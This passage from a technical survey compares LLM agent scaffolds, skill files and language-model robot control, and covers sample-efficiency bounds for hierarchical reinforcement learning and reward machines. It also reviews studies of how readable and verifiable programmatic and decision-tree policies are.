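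*Voyager* (2023), whose agent plays Minecraft by writing JavaScript, added a way to save and reuse code that worked. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one language-model agent proposes the next task based on the surroundings and inventory, a second writes code for it, and a third checks the outcome and explains failures, such as trying to make an iron sword without enough iron. Code that passes the check goes into a skill library, where later programs can call it. The agent discovered more items than earlier systems and could use its library to solve new tasks in a new world.

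Later systems kept these ideas and relaxed the original limits. SayCan could detect a failed skill only through the value functions at the next choice. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes successors to Code as Policies that monitor execution and revise the program while the robot works. One compiles the code into a behavior tree, a control structure that constrains what can run. Coding agents now also write standalone controllers that need no language model at run time. Voyager's library resembles the skill files of current agents, which hold written instructions and sometimes scripts.

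### Workflows and agents

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic proposed a distinction between workflows and agents that many developers now use. According to Willison's *Building effective agents*, they call a system a workflow if its developer fixes how the language models work together, and an agent if the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, adds that agents adapt to feedback and intermediate results.

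For example, a workflow for expense claims could read the receipt, extract the amount, compare it with a limit, and approve the claim or forward it to a manager. The model reads the receipt, but the developer's code sets the order of the steps. An agent would instead receive the goal and a set of tools. If the receipt was illegible, it could search the employee's email for another copy, a step the developer never wrote. The workflow is close to ordinary software with a language model inside some of its functions, while the agent is closer to a partial program made up of a loop with one open choice among all the actions.

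Many systems fall between the two. A developer might require a plan before any action, for instance, but leave its content to the model.

### The same model in different structures

Researchers measure what such requirements contribute by keeping the model fixed and varying its scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds, using five models, on 139 questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting without a separate plan. The second gives the same model three roles: a planner, an actor that carries out subtasks, and a rater that reviews progress and can request changes. In the third, the model writes a whole plan without using tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

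The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs that a software fault interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds shrinks from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap does not measure the effect of planning alone.

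The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and neither was better for every model. Opus did best with the three roles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it wrote one plan and followed it, and each correct answer then cost about half as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions when it followed a single plan.

On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and the plan-then-execute scaffold averaged 6.4. After a tool error, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 51% for plan-then-execute and 57% for the three-role scaffold. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length before acting may already make a plan, so these gains could be smaller in normal use.

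Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested a separate planner on 729 tasks in three business software platforms. The planner and executor used the same model and tools as the single agent. The table also includes Starace's comparison of the two planning scaffolds with Gemini:

| Model | Structure | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
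| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single agent | 72.7% | $0.56 per task |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planner and executor | 74.8% | $0.80 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 78.7% | $1.22 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Planner and executor | 78.8% | $1.41 per task |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Planner, actor and rater | 75.2% | $0.41 per correct answer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plan, then execute | 86.0% | $0.23 per correct answer |

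Each of Sonnet's scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its overall gain of 2.1 points may be due to chance. The planner helped Sonnet most on ERPNext, a platform where many tasks require several linked records. There it raised success from 67.6% to 74.4%, partly because it looked up what each field meant before the executor began. With Opus, the planner lowered success on the software platform GitLab from 80.2% to 76.1%.

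On coding tasks, the choice of scaffold can have very little effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Token use varied more between scaffolds. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The scaffolds differed in their tools and time limits, so the result is weak evidence about planning.

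Averages can also hide differences between tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five human-designed scaffolds on software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and 184 were solved by at least one of the five. The paper attributes the additional 37 to the choice of scaffold, but five attempts with the same scaffold would probably also solve more issues than one attempt.

Smaller studies are harder to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by four tasks out of 15, but chance could account for a change of about two. In a pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), one of 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of 15 runs without a plan.

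### Written procedures

A developer can also give the agent written procedures to consult while leaving it free to plan. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity. The files explain how to handle a type of problem but do not contain the answer to the task. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already know more about programming.

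In three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skill files before starting each task. Their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than those of agents with no files. Some agents never opened their files, and some files stated errors as fact. Voyager avoids part of this problem because it stores code only after checking that it worked.

People rarely have a well-chosen file ready for every task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, used 84 of the same tasks and made the conditions gradually more realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 had these success rates:

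| Skill files available | Success |
|---|---|
| Chosen for the task, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Chosen for the task, and the agent decides whether to load them | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant files | 43.5% |
| The agent searches 34,000 files, including the chosen ones | 40.1% |
| The agent searches 34,000 files, without the chosen ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

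Two weaker models did slightly worse in the second-to-last condition than with no files. Even good files can lower success. *SoK* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of SkillsBench, agents did worse on 16 of 84 tasks when they had the files. The largest drop was on a task that the model already did well, where the file gave conflicting guidance.

### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

Some results suggest that added structure matters less as models get stronger. A separate planner gave Sonnet a small gain and the stronger Opus almost none, and Bechard and colleagues conclude that the planner mainly makes up for weaknesses in the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores with Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from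 73.2% to 77.6%, although this range mixes two models.

Starace predicted the same trend but found it only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Gains from skill files don't follow a simple trend either. In SkillsBench, the weakest model gained 4.1 points, while GPT-5.5, which scored highest without the files, gained 15.8 in the same scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that supplied procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

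The most likely explanation is that structure stops helping once a model can do the task without it, but still helps on harder tasks or where the model lacks specialist knowledge. All of these studies predate the models released in November 2026.

### Training the planner

The planners in these comparisons were general-purpose models with a prompt, so the results do not show what training a planner for its role would add. Reinforcement learning can train the planner by treating the whole plan as one action in the policy-gradient rule. The return is 1 if the executor completes the task and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is the usual success rate on that task. Suppose the planner writes four plans and the executor succeeds with one. With a baseline of 0.25, the successful plan gets a weight of 0.75 in the update and each of the others gets −0.25.

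A correct plan can get a negative weight because the executor dropped a cup, so over many attempts the planner learns what its executor can do. If the executor completes a plan of three large steps 50% of the time and an equivalent plan of six small steps 80% of the time, training favors the six steps. SayCan gets similar information from its value functions but keeps it separate from the language model. A designer who replaces the robot's skills can also replace the value functions for those skills, whereas a trained planner may need more training.

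A lighter method leaves the planner unchanged and learns only which of its suggestions work. For example, Bhatia and colleagues' learner chooses among suggested robot commands. Designers can instead train the executor by turning the planner's subgoals into rewards.

### Planning models and control models in robots

One practical reason to separate planning from control in robots is that language models can be too slow to control them directly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while the language models they tested produced fewer than one every two seconds. A language model can instead send occasional instructions to a faster control model.

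The best language model completed only 5.5% of the simulated kitchen tasks when it moved the robot arm itself. Every language model did substantially better when a vision-language-action model proposed movements for it to accept, change or replace. But every pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the language model sometimes overruled good movements. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete alone, several pairs had some success, and the pair with Claude Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

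Those tests date from July 2026, and newer language models control robots much better. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, paired with the control model π0.5, succeeded 48% of the time on part of the RoboDojo robot benchmark. The newer models also do well without a control model. The company XDOF tests two-armed robots on 16 physical tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

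Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared three ways of using GPT-6 Astra on one physical robot, with 20 scenes per test. On the harder test, putting a named object in the right container, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose the movements itself from camera images, at about $5 per attempt. A program Astra had written in advance succeeded 30% of the time on the same test and almost always failed on oddly shaped objects. When Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements, the approach closest to SayCan, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. It had text descriptions instead of images in that case, which may explain part of the failure.

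Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid in November. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal, and these four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together placed only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

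Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, general language models held the top two places in an index of robot performance, ahead of every model built for robot control. They were still slow and expensive to run, so pairing them with a fast control model may remain useful even if it no longer gives the best scores.

### How plans fail

A plan can call for a step that the agent cannot perform. Bechard and colleagues gave an agent 83 ready-made tools for ServiceNow, a platform for managing office services, and asked it to order an iPad. The agent found the iPad in the catalog but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket. Missing tools made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. On the full set of 729 tasks, Sonnet completed 32.9% with ready-made tools and 73.5% with one general tool that could send any request to the platform.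 The general tool was also cheaper, at $0.15 per task instead of $0.51.

A plan may also include a step before its preconditions are met. For example, a robot can't pick up a sponge until it has found one. SayCan's value functions detect some of these missing preconditions before the robot acts, and Voyager's checking agent detects them afterward. A symbolic planner detects every missing precondition that its operators list.

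Plans also fail when the agent does not revise them. Berman and colleagues gave models a map of a hallway and had them write every movement command in advance, with no camera. Practice runs helped on a simple L-shaped course, but on a longer one, the two models they tested never reached the end, even after 20 runs. Even with feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3% and its predecessor 15% when invisible walls blocked the direct route to a goal.

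Finally, the agent may write a sensible plan and not follow it, because the plan is only text in its prompt. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) studied agents that choose training data for other models. Light guidance, such as a list of possible strategies, often changed the agents' wording more than their methods. A stricter procedure, which required them to adapt methods from published papers, changed what they did and led to the best result.

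When an agent controls a robot, its account of a situation may not match the physical world. Opus 4.6 was steering a four-legged robot around an office, with a crosshair drawn on the robot's camera image. It noticed a small trash can, stated that it was left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot straight into it.

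## How much experience written structure saves

How much experience written structure saves depends largely on how hard the reward is to find without it. With Parr and Russell's machines, a maze learner needed only about 3% of the experience to reach the same level as a learner without them. In KeepAway, the rule about holding the ball did not make teams learn any faster.

### Finding the first reward

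Suppose a task has four subgoals, and an agent acting at random reaches each of them in one episode out of ten. If the agent earns a reward only when it reaches all four in the same episode, its chance per episode is 0.1⁴, so the first reward takes about 10,000 episodes on average. If it instead gets a signal for each subgoal and learns to reach one before looking for the next, it needs about 10 episodes to find each subgoal and, say, 200 more to practice reaching it, for a total of 840. A fifth subgoal would raise the 10,000 to 100,000, but the 840 only to 1,050.

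An incomplete list of subgoals still helps. If the designer names only the first two of four, the agent finds them in about 20 episodes and then takes about 100 more to reach the other two together by chance.

The figure of 10,000 assumes the chances of reaching each subgoal are independent. They might not be if, for example, the toolshed stands beside the trees. If an agent that has reached one subgoal reaches the next half the time, the first reward takes 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 episodes without structure. The figure also assumes random exploration, and agents with novelty bonuses got far in Montezuma's Revenge without named subgoals.

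The figure of 40 holds only if the detectors work, the task needs these subgoals, and the agent can repeat what it has learned. If each learned skill works only 80% of the time, finding all four subgoals takes about 58 episodes (10 + 12.5 + 15.6 + 19.5). That is still few, but the finished agent completes the task in only 41% of attempts (0.8⁴).

### Other sources of saving

The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) groups the benefits of hierarchy under exploration, credit assignment (working out which actions led to a reward) and transfer to new tasks. Written structure can save experience in at least four ways:

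| Source of saving | Example | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser reward | The four subgoals above, before learning time | 10,000 episodes | 40 episodes |
| Exploring in longer stretches | 100 random steps on an open floor, keeping each direction for 10 steps | About 10 squares from the start | About 32 squares |
| Reusing subpolicies | The ten crafting sketches, at 200 episodes per skill | 6,400 episodes for 32 entries | 1,600 episodes for eight names |
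| Ignoring irrelevant state | Ten yes-or-no facts that do not affect the route | 1,024 copies of each value | One copy |

The typical distance a random walk covers from its start grows with the square root of the number of independent choices, so ten choices of ten steps each lead about 10 × √10, or 32, squares away. Most structured learners benefit from several of these sources at once, and a final score doesn't show how much each one contributed.

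### An experiment that separated them

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested some of the sources one at a time. In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, push a block out of its way, or push a block to a target. In their main hierarchical learner, HIRO, an upper network picks a position for the robot to reach every 10 steps. A lower network controls the joints and earns reward for getting closer to that position. The agent learns both policies, so the main structure the designer writes is the use of positions as subgoals. Over 10 million steps, HIRO did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

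The researchers first varied the length of the stretches, separately for training and exploration. In training, stretches longer than one step were crucial on two tasks, but lengthening them further brought no clear gain. In exploration, longer stretches tended to help on three tasks. Even when HIRO picked a new position at every step, it often did much better than the flat agents.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent on 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. When each update used the reward from three steps instead of one, the shadow agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. A flat policy could therefore learn the behavior once it had good experience.

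Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave flat agents two ways of exploring in longer stretches. "Explore & Exploit" switches between a policy trained on the task's reward and one trained to walk to random positions. "Switching Ensemble" trains five policies on the task's reward and switches among them at random. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration.

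This result bears more on whether an agent needs separate levels of control than on the value of a designer's knowledge. Explore & Exploit still used positions as goals, so it kept the knowledge that positions are useful subgoals. The experiments did not test reuse across tasks. Nachum and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone in which options improved exploration only when designed with a great deal of knowledge about the task. Replaying stored experience gave a flat agent most of the other gains.

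### Later evidence on exploration

Exploration cannot fully explain why hierarchy helps, because hierarchy also helps agents that learn only from fixed recordings, as Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*. On one maze dataset, a hierarchical learner succeeded 90% of the time and a comparable flat one 16%.

Part of the reason is that a distant goal gives a weak signal. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, wasting a step lowers the return by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 away. Small errors in the value estimates hide the second difference. Nearby subgoals make good actions easier to recognize, and recordings also contain more good examples of reaching them. Zhou and Kao used subgoals only during training. They trained a flat policy to copy one that had practiced on nearby goals, and it matched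 or beat the best earlier methods across 20 datasets.

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also removed hierarchy's advantage in exploration by generating the training data with a flat policy. Hierarchical learners still generally did better, although the benefit seemed to shrink as the number of levels grew.

Results on NetHack also suggest that the gain comes from exploration. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), the written structure was a set of five rewards, given for revealing the map, going back up a level, wearing better armor, eating and gaining in-game experience. A controller learned how much weight to give each one as the game went on. This agent learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps, and was still ahead at 40 billion, so the structure improved the final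 result but required more training early on. Having the controller discount distant rewards less had little effect, while adding more of the five rewards generally helped. Matthews and colleagues infer that the gain came from exploration, but they did not run a test like the one with the shadow agent.

### A bound for repeated subproblems

Theorists measure learning by regret, which is the reward an agent loses while it learns, compared with always following the best policy. Wen, Precup and colleagues, in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), study tasks made of small subproblems that repeat, such as a building with many identical rooms. Before each episode, their learner draws a model of the environment that fits its experience so far, and then follows a plan for that model. Over T episodes, its expected regret is at most

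E[V* − V̂] · T + O( H^1.5 · M · √K · √(A · T · log(A · K · H · τ · T)) )

Here V* is the best possible return, and V̂ is the return of the plan the planner would make if it knew the true environment. With an exact planner, the first term is zero. H is an upper bound on the average episode length, and τ is an upper bound on the length of any episode. A is the number of actions, M is the number of states in the largest subproblem including its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of subproblem. The O notation omits a constant factor. The corresponding bound for a flat learner has |S|, the total number of states, in place of M√K.

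Take a ring of 100 rooms with 25 squares each, a door to the room on either side, and a goal in one room. Then |S| is 2,500, and M is 27 because each room has two exits. If all the rooms without the goal are identical, K is 2:

| Kinds of room (K) | M√K | Reduction in the regret bound | Reduction in episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 65 times | About 4,300 times |
| 10 | 85 | 29 times | About 860 times |
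| 100 | 270 | 9 times | About 86 times |

The last column is the square of the one before it, because the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√T. The written structure saves experience even if every room is different, because the learner knows that a move can only lead to a square in the same room or just outside its doors.

These ratios are more useful than the absolute numbers. Suppose H is 500, there are four actions, and the agent may lose at most a tenth of H per episode on average. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula gives about 290 million episodes for two kinds of room and 1.25 trillion for the flat learner. In practice a flat learner needs far less experience. Parr and Russell's flat learner took 9 million iterations to match the early performance of their machines in a larger maze.

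The learner also has to know in advance where each room begins and which rooms are the same. Peer reviewers of *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2020) noted that agents rarely have this knowledge, that the repetition has to be exact, and that the paper contains no experiments.

### Learning both levels at once

Earlier work such as *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) took the subpolicies, or options, as given. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the number of episodes needed by an agent that learns the subpolicies and the choice among them together. When the only reward is for reaching a goal, this bound is lower than the bound for a flat learner by a factor equal to the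 number of rooms. For other rewards, it is lower only if the number of rooms exceeds the square of the number of steps allowed in each, so with 100 rooms and 12 steps per room the hierarchical bound is higher, because 12² is 144.

The proof requires an agent that has nearly solved a subproblem to leave it in nearly the same way as an agent that has fully solved it. Suppose a room has one exit worth 1 and another worth 0.99. An agent that always takes the second exit has nearly solved the room but ends up in a different place, so the upper level learns from misleading results. In every example known to meet the requirement, the best subpolicy always ends in the same state.

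Jonsson and colleagues tested the hierarchical method on buildings with 4 to 324 small rooms. The number of episodes it needed to certify its policy grew only with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat method became too slow to run at 121 rooms. In the smallest buildings, the hierarchical method took longer than the flat one to certify its policy but found a good policy in fewer episodes.

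### Bounds and measurements for reward machines

A reward machine with Q states multiplies the number of states a simple learner has to explore by Q. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids some of this extra exploration. For machines with predictable transitions, its regret bound is smaller than a standard learner's by a factor of Q to Q² in moderately long runs and √Q to Q^1.5 in very long ones. For a six-state machine, these factors are 6 to 36 and 2.4 to 15, respectively.

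*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) gives a bound whose leading term does not contain the number of machine states. However, another term is 2,500 · H² · O² · A^1.5 times a logarithmic factor, where H is the number of steps per episode, O is the number of environment states and A is the number of actions. With 50 steps, 100 states and four actions, this term alone is at least 500 billion, so the bound is informative only for extremely long runs.

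*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) provides both a guarantee and measurements. R-Max, an existing method, tries each action in each state until it has enough data to predict the result. On a floor of 108 squares with four actions, six machine states and 39 tries per action, R-Max needs 108 × 4 × 6 × 39 = 101,088 observations. The paper's method, QR-Max, learns the effects of movement once for all machine states, so it needs 108 × 4 × 39 observations for the floor and 108 × 6 for the machine, or 17,496 in total.

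They counted the steps each learner took to find an optimal policy, averaged over ten runs. All the learners could observe the machine's current state:

| Learner | Knows the machine's rules | 10-by-10 grid | 12-by-9 office | 15-by-15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Max | No | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | No | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-Max with the rules | Yes | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
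| QRM | Yes | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |

Giving QR-Max the rules cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.5 to 8. QRM had the same rules and still needed far more steps, so how a learner uses structure can matter more than whether it has any. QRM needed more steps partly because it does not build a model of the environment. In the maze, it was stuck for a long time on a nearby coffee machine with a much smaller reward.

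### Experience saved now and reward lost later

Structure that excludes the best policy has a cost that grows with time. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) splits the regret of a learner with options into two parts:

regret = regret in learning to choose among the options + T × (best average reward − best average reward with the options)

T here counts single steps. Suppose a flat learner's regret is 20√T. With options it falls to 5√T, but the best policy that the options allow earns 0.001 less per step:

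| Steps | Flat learner's regret | Regret with options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| 225 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 632,000 | 1,158,000 |

The options are a good choice for a short run but a poor one for a long run. A designer can avoid the permanent loss by also allowing single steps, but the agent then saves less experience early on.

Structure can increase or reduce computation. CRM caused a 38-fold slowdown in the crafting game. In the ring of rooms, Wen and colleagues' method plans from door to door, which takes roughly 180 times less computation per episode than planning over every square and loses nothing if moves always succeed.

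### What a fair comparison counts

A fair comparison gives the flat agent the same information as the hierarchical one. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the flat agent had all the human data that the hierarchical agent had, including the written instructions. It learned the simpler tasks but not the harder ones, so the hierarchy's advantage did not come from extra data. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) compared a hierarchical agent with a strong flat agent that differed from it only where necessary. On average over eight tasks, the two performed about equally well.

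The comparison should also include any earlier training of the subpolicies, computing time, final performance and tuning effort. Flat agents can need a lot of tuning too. Trying every combination of five possible weights for each of the five NetHack rewards would take 3,125 training runs. Matthews and colleagues' controller avoids this search by learning the weights.

Papers usually report environment steps and sometimes computing time, but almost never the designer's effort, which Long and Fox found no useful way to measure. Whether structure is worth writing can depend on that effort. On the office floor, QR-Max with the rules needed about 269,000 fewer steps than R-Max. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second would finish those extra steps in four and a half minutes, less time than it takes to write most reward machines, but a robot that takes one step per second would need 75 hours.

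The count should also include training runs with failed versions of the structure, such as the reward machines that Castanyer and colleagues had to correct.

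## Reading, checking and constraining an agent through its structure

A designer may write task structure to save experience, but also to make an agent that people can understand and control, even if it learns more slowly. The second aim involves three separate claims: that people can read the structure, that software can prove things about it, and that it limits what the agent does. A structure can satisfy one of these without satisfying the others. For example, a two-state reward machine is easy to read but leaves every action open to the agent, and a decision tree with hundreds of branches is too large for a person to follow, although software can check it in seconds.

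### How well people understand specifications

Researchers often call programs, trees and formulas readable without testing them on readers. Verma and colleagues, for example, describe their driving programs as human-readable by construction. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

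Siu and colleagues then tested 62 people, some trained in formal logic. Each participant saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include numbers and time limits. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win, whether some plans that followed it could lose, or whether no plan could follow it. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

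Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident when they were wrong. Accepting a faulty rule is the more dangerous kind of error for anyone who relies on the rule for safety. Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

Dividing a specification into levels may make it easier to understand. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people with scientific or technical backgrounds answered questions about a block-sorting robot. They got 65.0% right with ordinary formulas and 86.3% with hierarchical ones. The study excluded people who scored poorly, so both figures are probably too high for readers in general.

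Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do next. Each person received the car's policy as a decision tree, a program, a written description or a simplified description. People with the tree predicted significantly better than people with either description, but participants rated the simplified description more useful than the tree. Participants with little computing experience also predicted better from the simplified description. Asking people whether they find a policy readable is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what it will do.

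A model's size also affects how easily people can understand it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can consider all of it at once, which is possible only for small trees. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites Lipton's argument that a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a deep tree. Because studies with people are expensive, the paper proposes measuring the time and memory a policy needs to choose an action. This avoids the expense but measures the policy's complexity, not how well people understand it.

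### Readability scores from language models

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models in place of human readers. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in plain English, without going through it line by line. Another copy tries to rebuild the program from only that explanation and a description of the programming language. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon. The program's score is how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original's behavior.

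They tested the score on programs that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game, and then added useless lines that did not change what the programs did. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original:

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by automatic search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

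Another program picked at random from the 20 agreed with the original on 73.3% of actions, so by this measure, explanations of the most cluttered programs did no better than a random pick.

The score is therefore sensitive to clutter, but Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with how well real readers understand the program. They note that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than the people who need to read the program, and they still regard studies with people as the gold standard.

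### Readable programs with unreadable parts

Bashir and colleagues also point out that a neural network counts as a program, in a language whose statements add layers and units. Writing a policy as a program does not make it readable if the program calls such a network. If a designer replaced the body of `go_to` in the coffee program with a trained network, a reader would still see that the robot fetches coffee before going to the office, but not how it gets there. Policy sketches and SayCan's lists of skills have the same limitation.

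The designer can add a test after each call, such as whether the robot has reached its target. This would catch a navigation routine that stays put, as Andre and Russell's did, but not one that reaches the office by walking over the decorations.

### Proofs about a driving program

Verma and colleagues used standard verification software to prove two kinds of property of their driving programs. One is smoothness. If the changes in engine speed over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The constants in the program, which appeared earlier, show why:

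| Source of change in the command | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Damping term | 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293 |
| Current error | 3.97 × 0.006 = 0.024 |
| Sum of recent errors | Less than 0.001 |
| Switching between the targets 0.44 and 0.40 | (3.97 + 5 × 0.01) × 0.04 = 0.161 |
| Total | About 0.48 |

The other property limits the acceleration command, which stays between −54.53 and 53.03 if the engine speed and track position stay within their normal ranges. Verma and colleagues call such bounds "not very useful" in this simulator, which cuts off extreme commands anyway.

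Both proofs concern only the numbers that the program sends to the car, so the car could still hit a wall. Proving that it won't would require a model of how the car moves and where the track goes.

### Decision trees extracted from networks

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved stronger properties with a method called VIPER. Like NDPS, it imitates a trained neural network, but with a decision tree. VIPER also takes into account how much a mistake would cost. It samples each recorded state s in proportion to

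V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the difference in value between the network's policy and the worst available action. If the worst action would lose 10 points in one state and 0.1 in another, VIPER samples the first state 100 times as often. On Atari Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score. An earlier method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

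The proofs vary greatly in strength:

| Task | Size of tree | What the software proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes, before a repair | The player never loses | The ball starts in the upper half, loses no speed and has a minimum vertical speed |
| Moving a cart with an upright pole | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | A linear approximation of the motion |
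| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes, with linear formulas | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance | A polynomial approximation of the motion |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to the input do not change the action, at five positions | None about how the game works |

To prove that the player never loses simplified Pong, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from its new position. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but when Bastani and colleagues ran the check, the software found a counterexample. If the ball started near the edge, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Either adding a node to the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed this, and the software then completed the proof in under five seconds. The original network did not have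 this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

The balancing task also shows that a perfect score can guarantee little. The first network and the tree that imitated it both kept the pole from falling, but neither reliably brought it back to balance. Bastani and colleagues had to imitate a different controller to get a tree that did.

The result for Atari Pong is the weakest because no model of the game was available. The tree was tested for robustness to small changes, but a tree that always moved the paddle the wrong way would pass that test too. The Pong tree is also not readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through VIPER's large trees, even though every decision follows explicit rules. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not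 find the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may sometimes do as well.

### Shields

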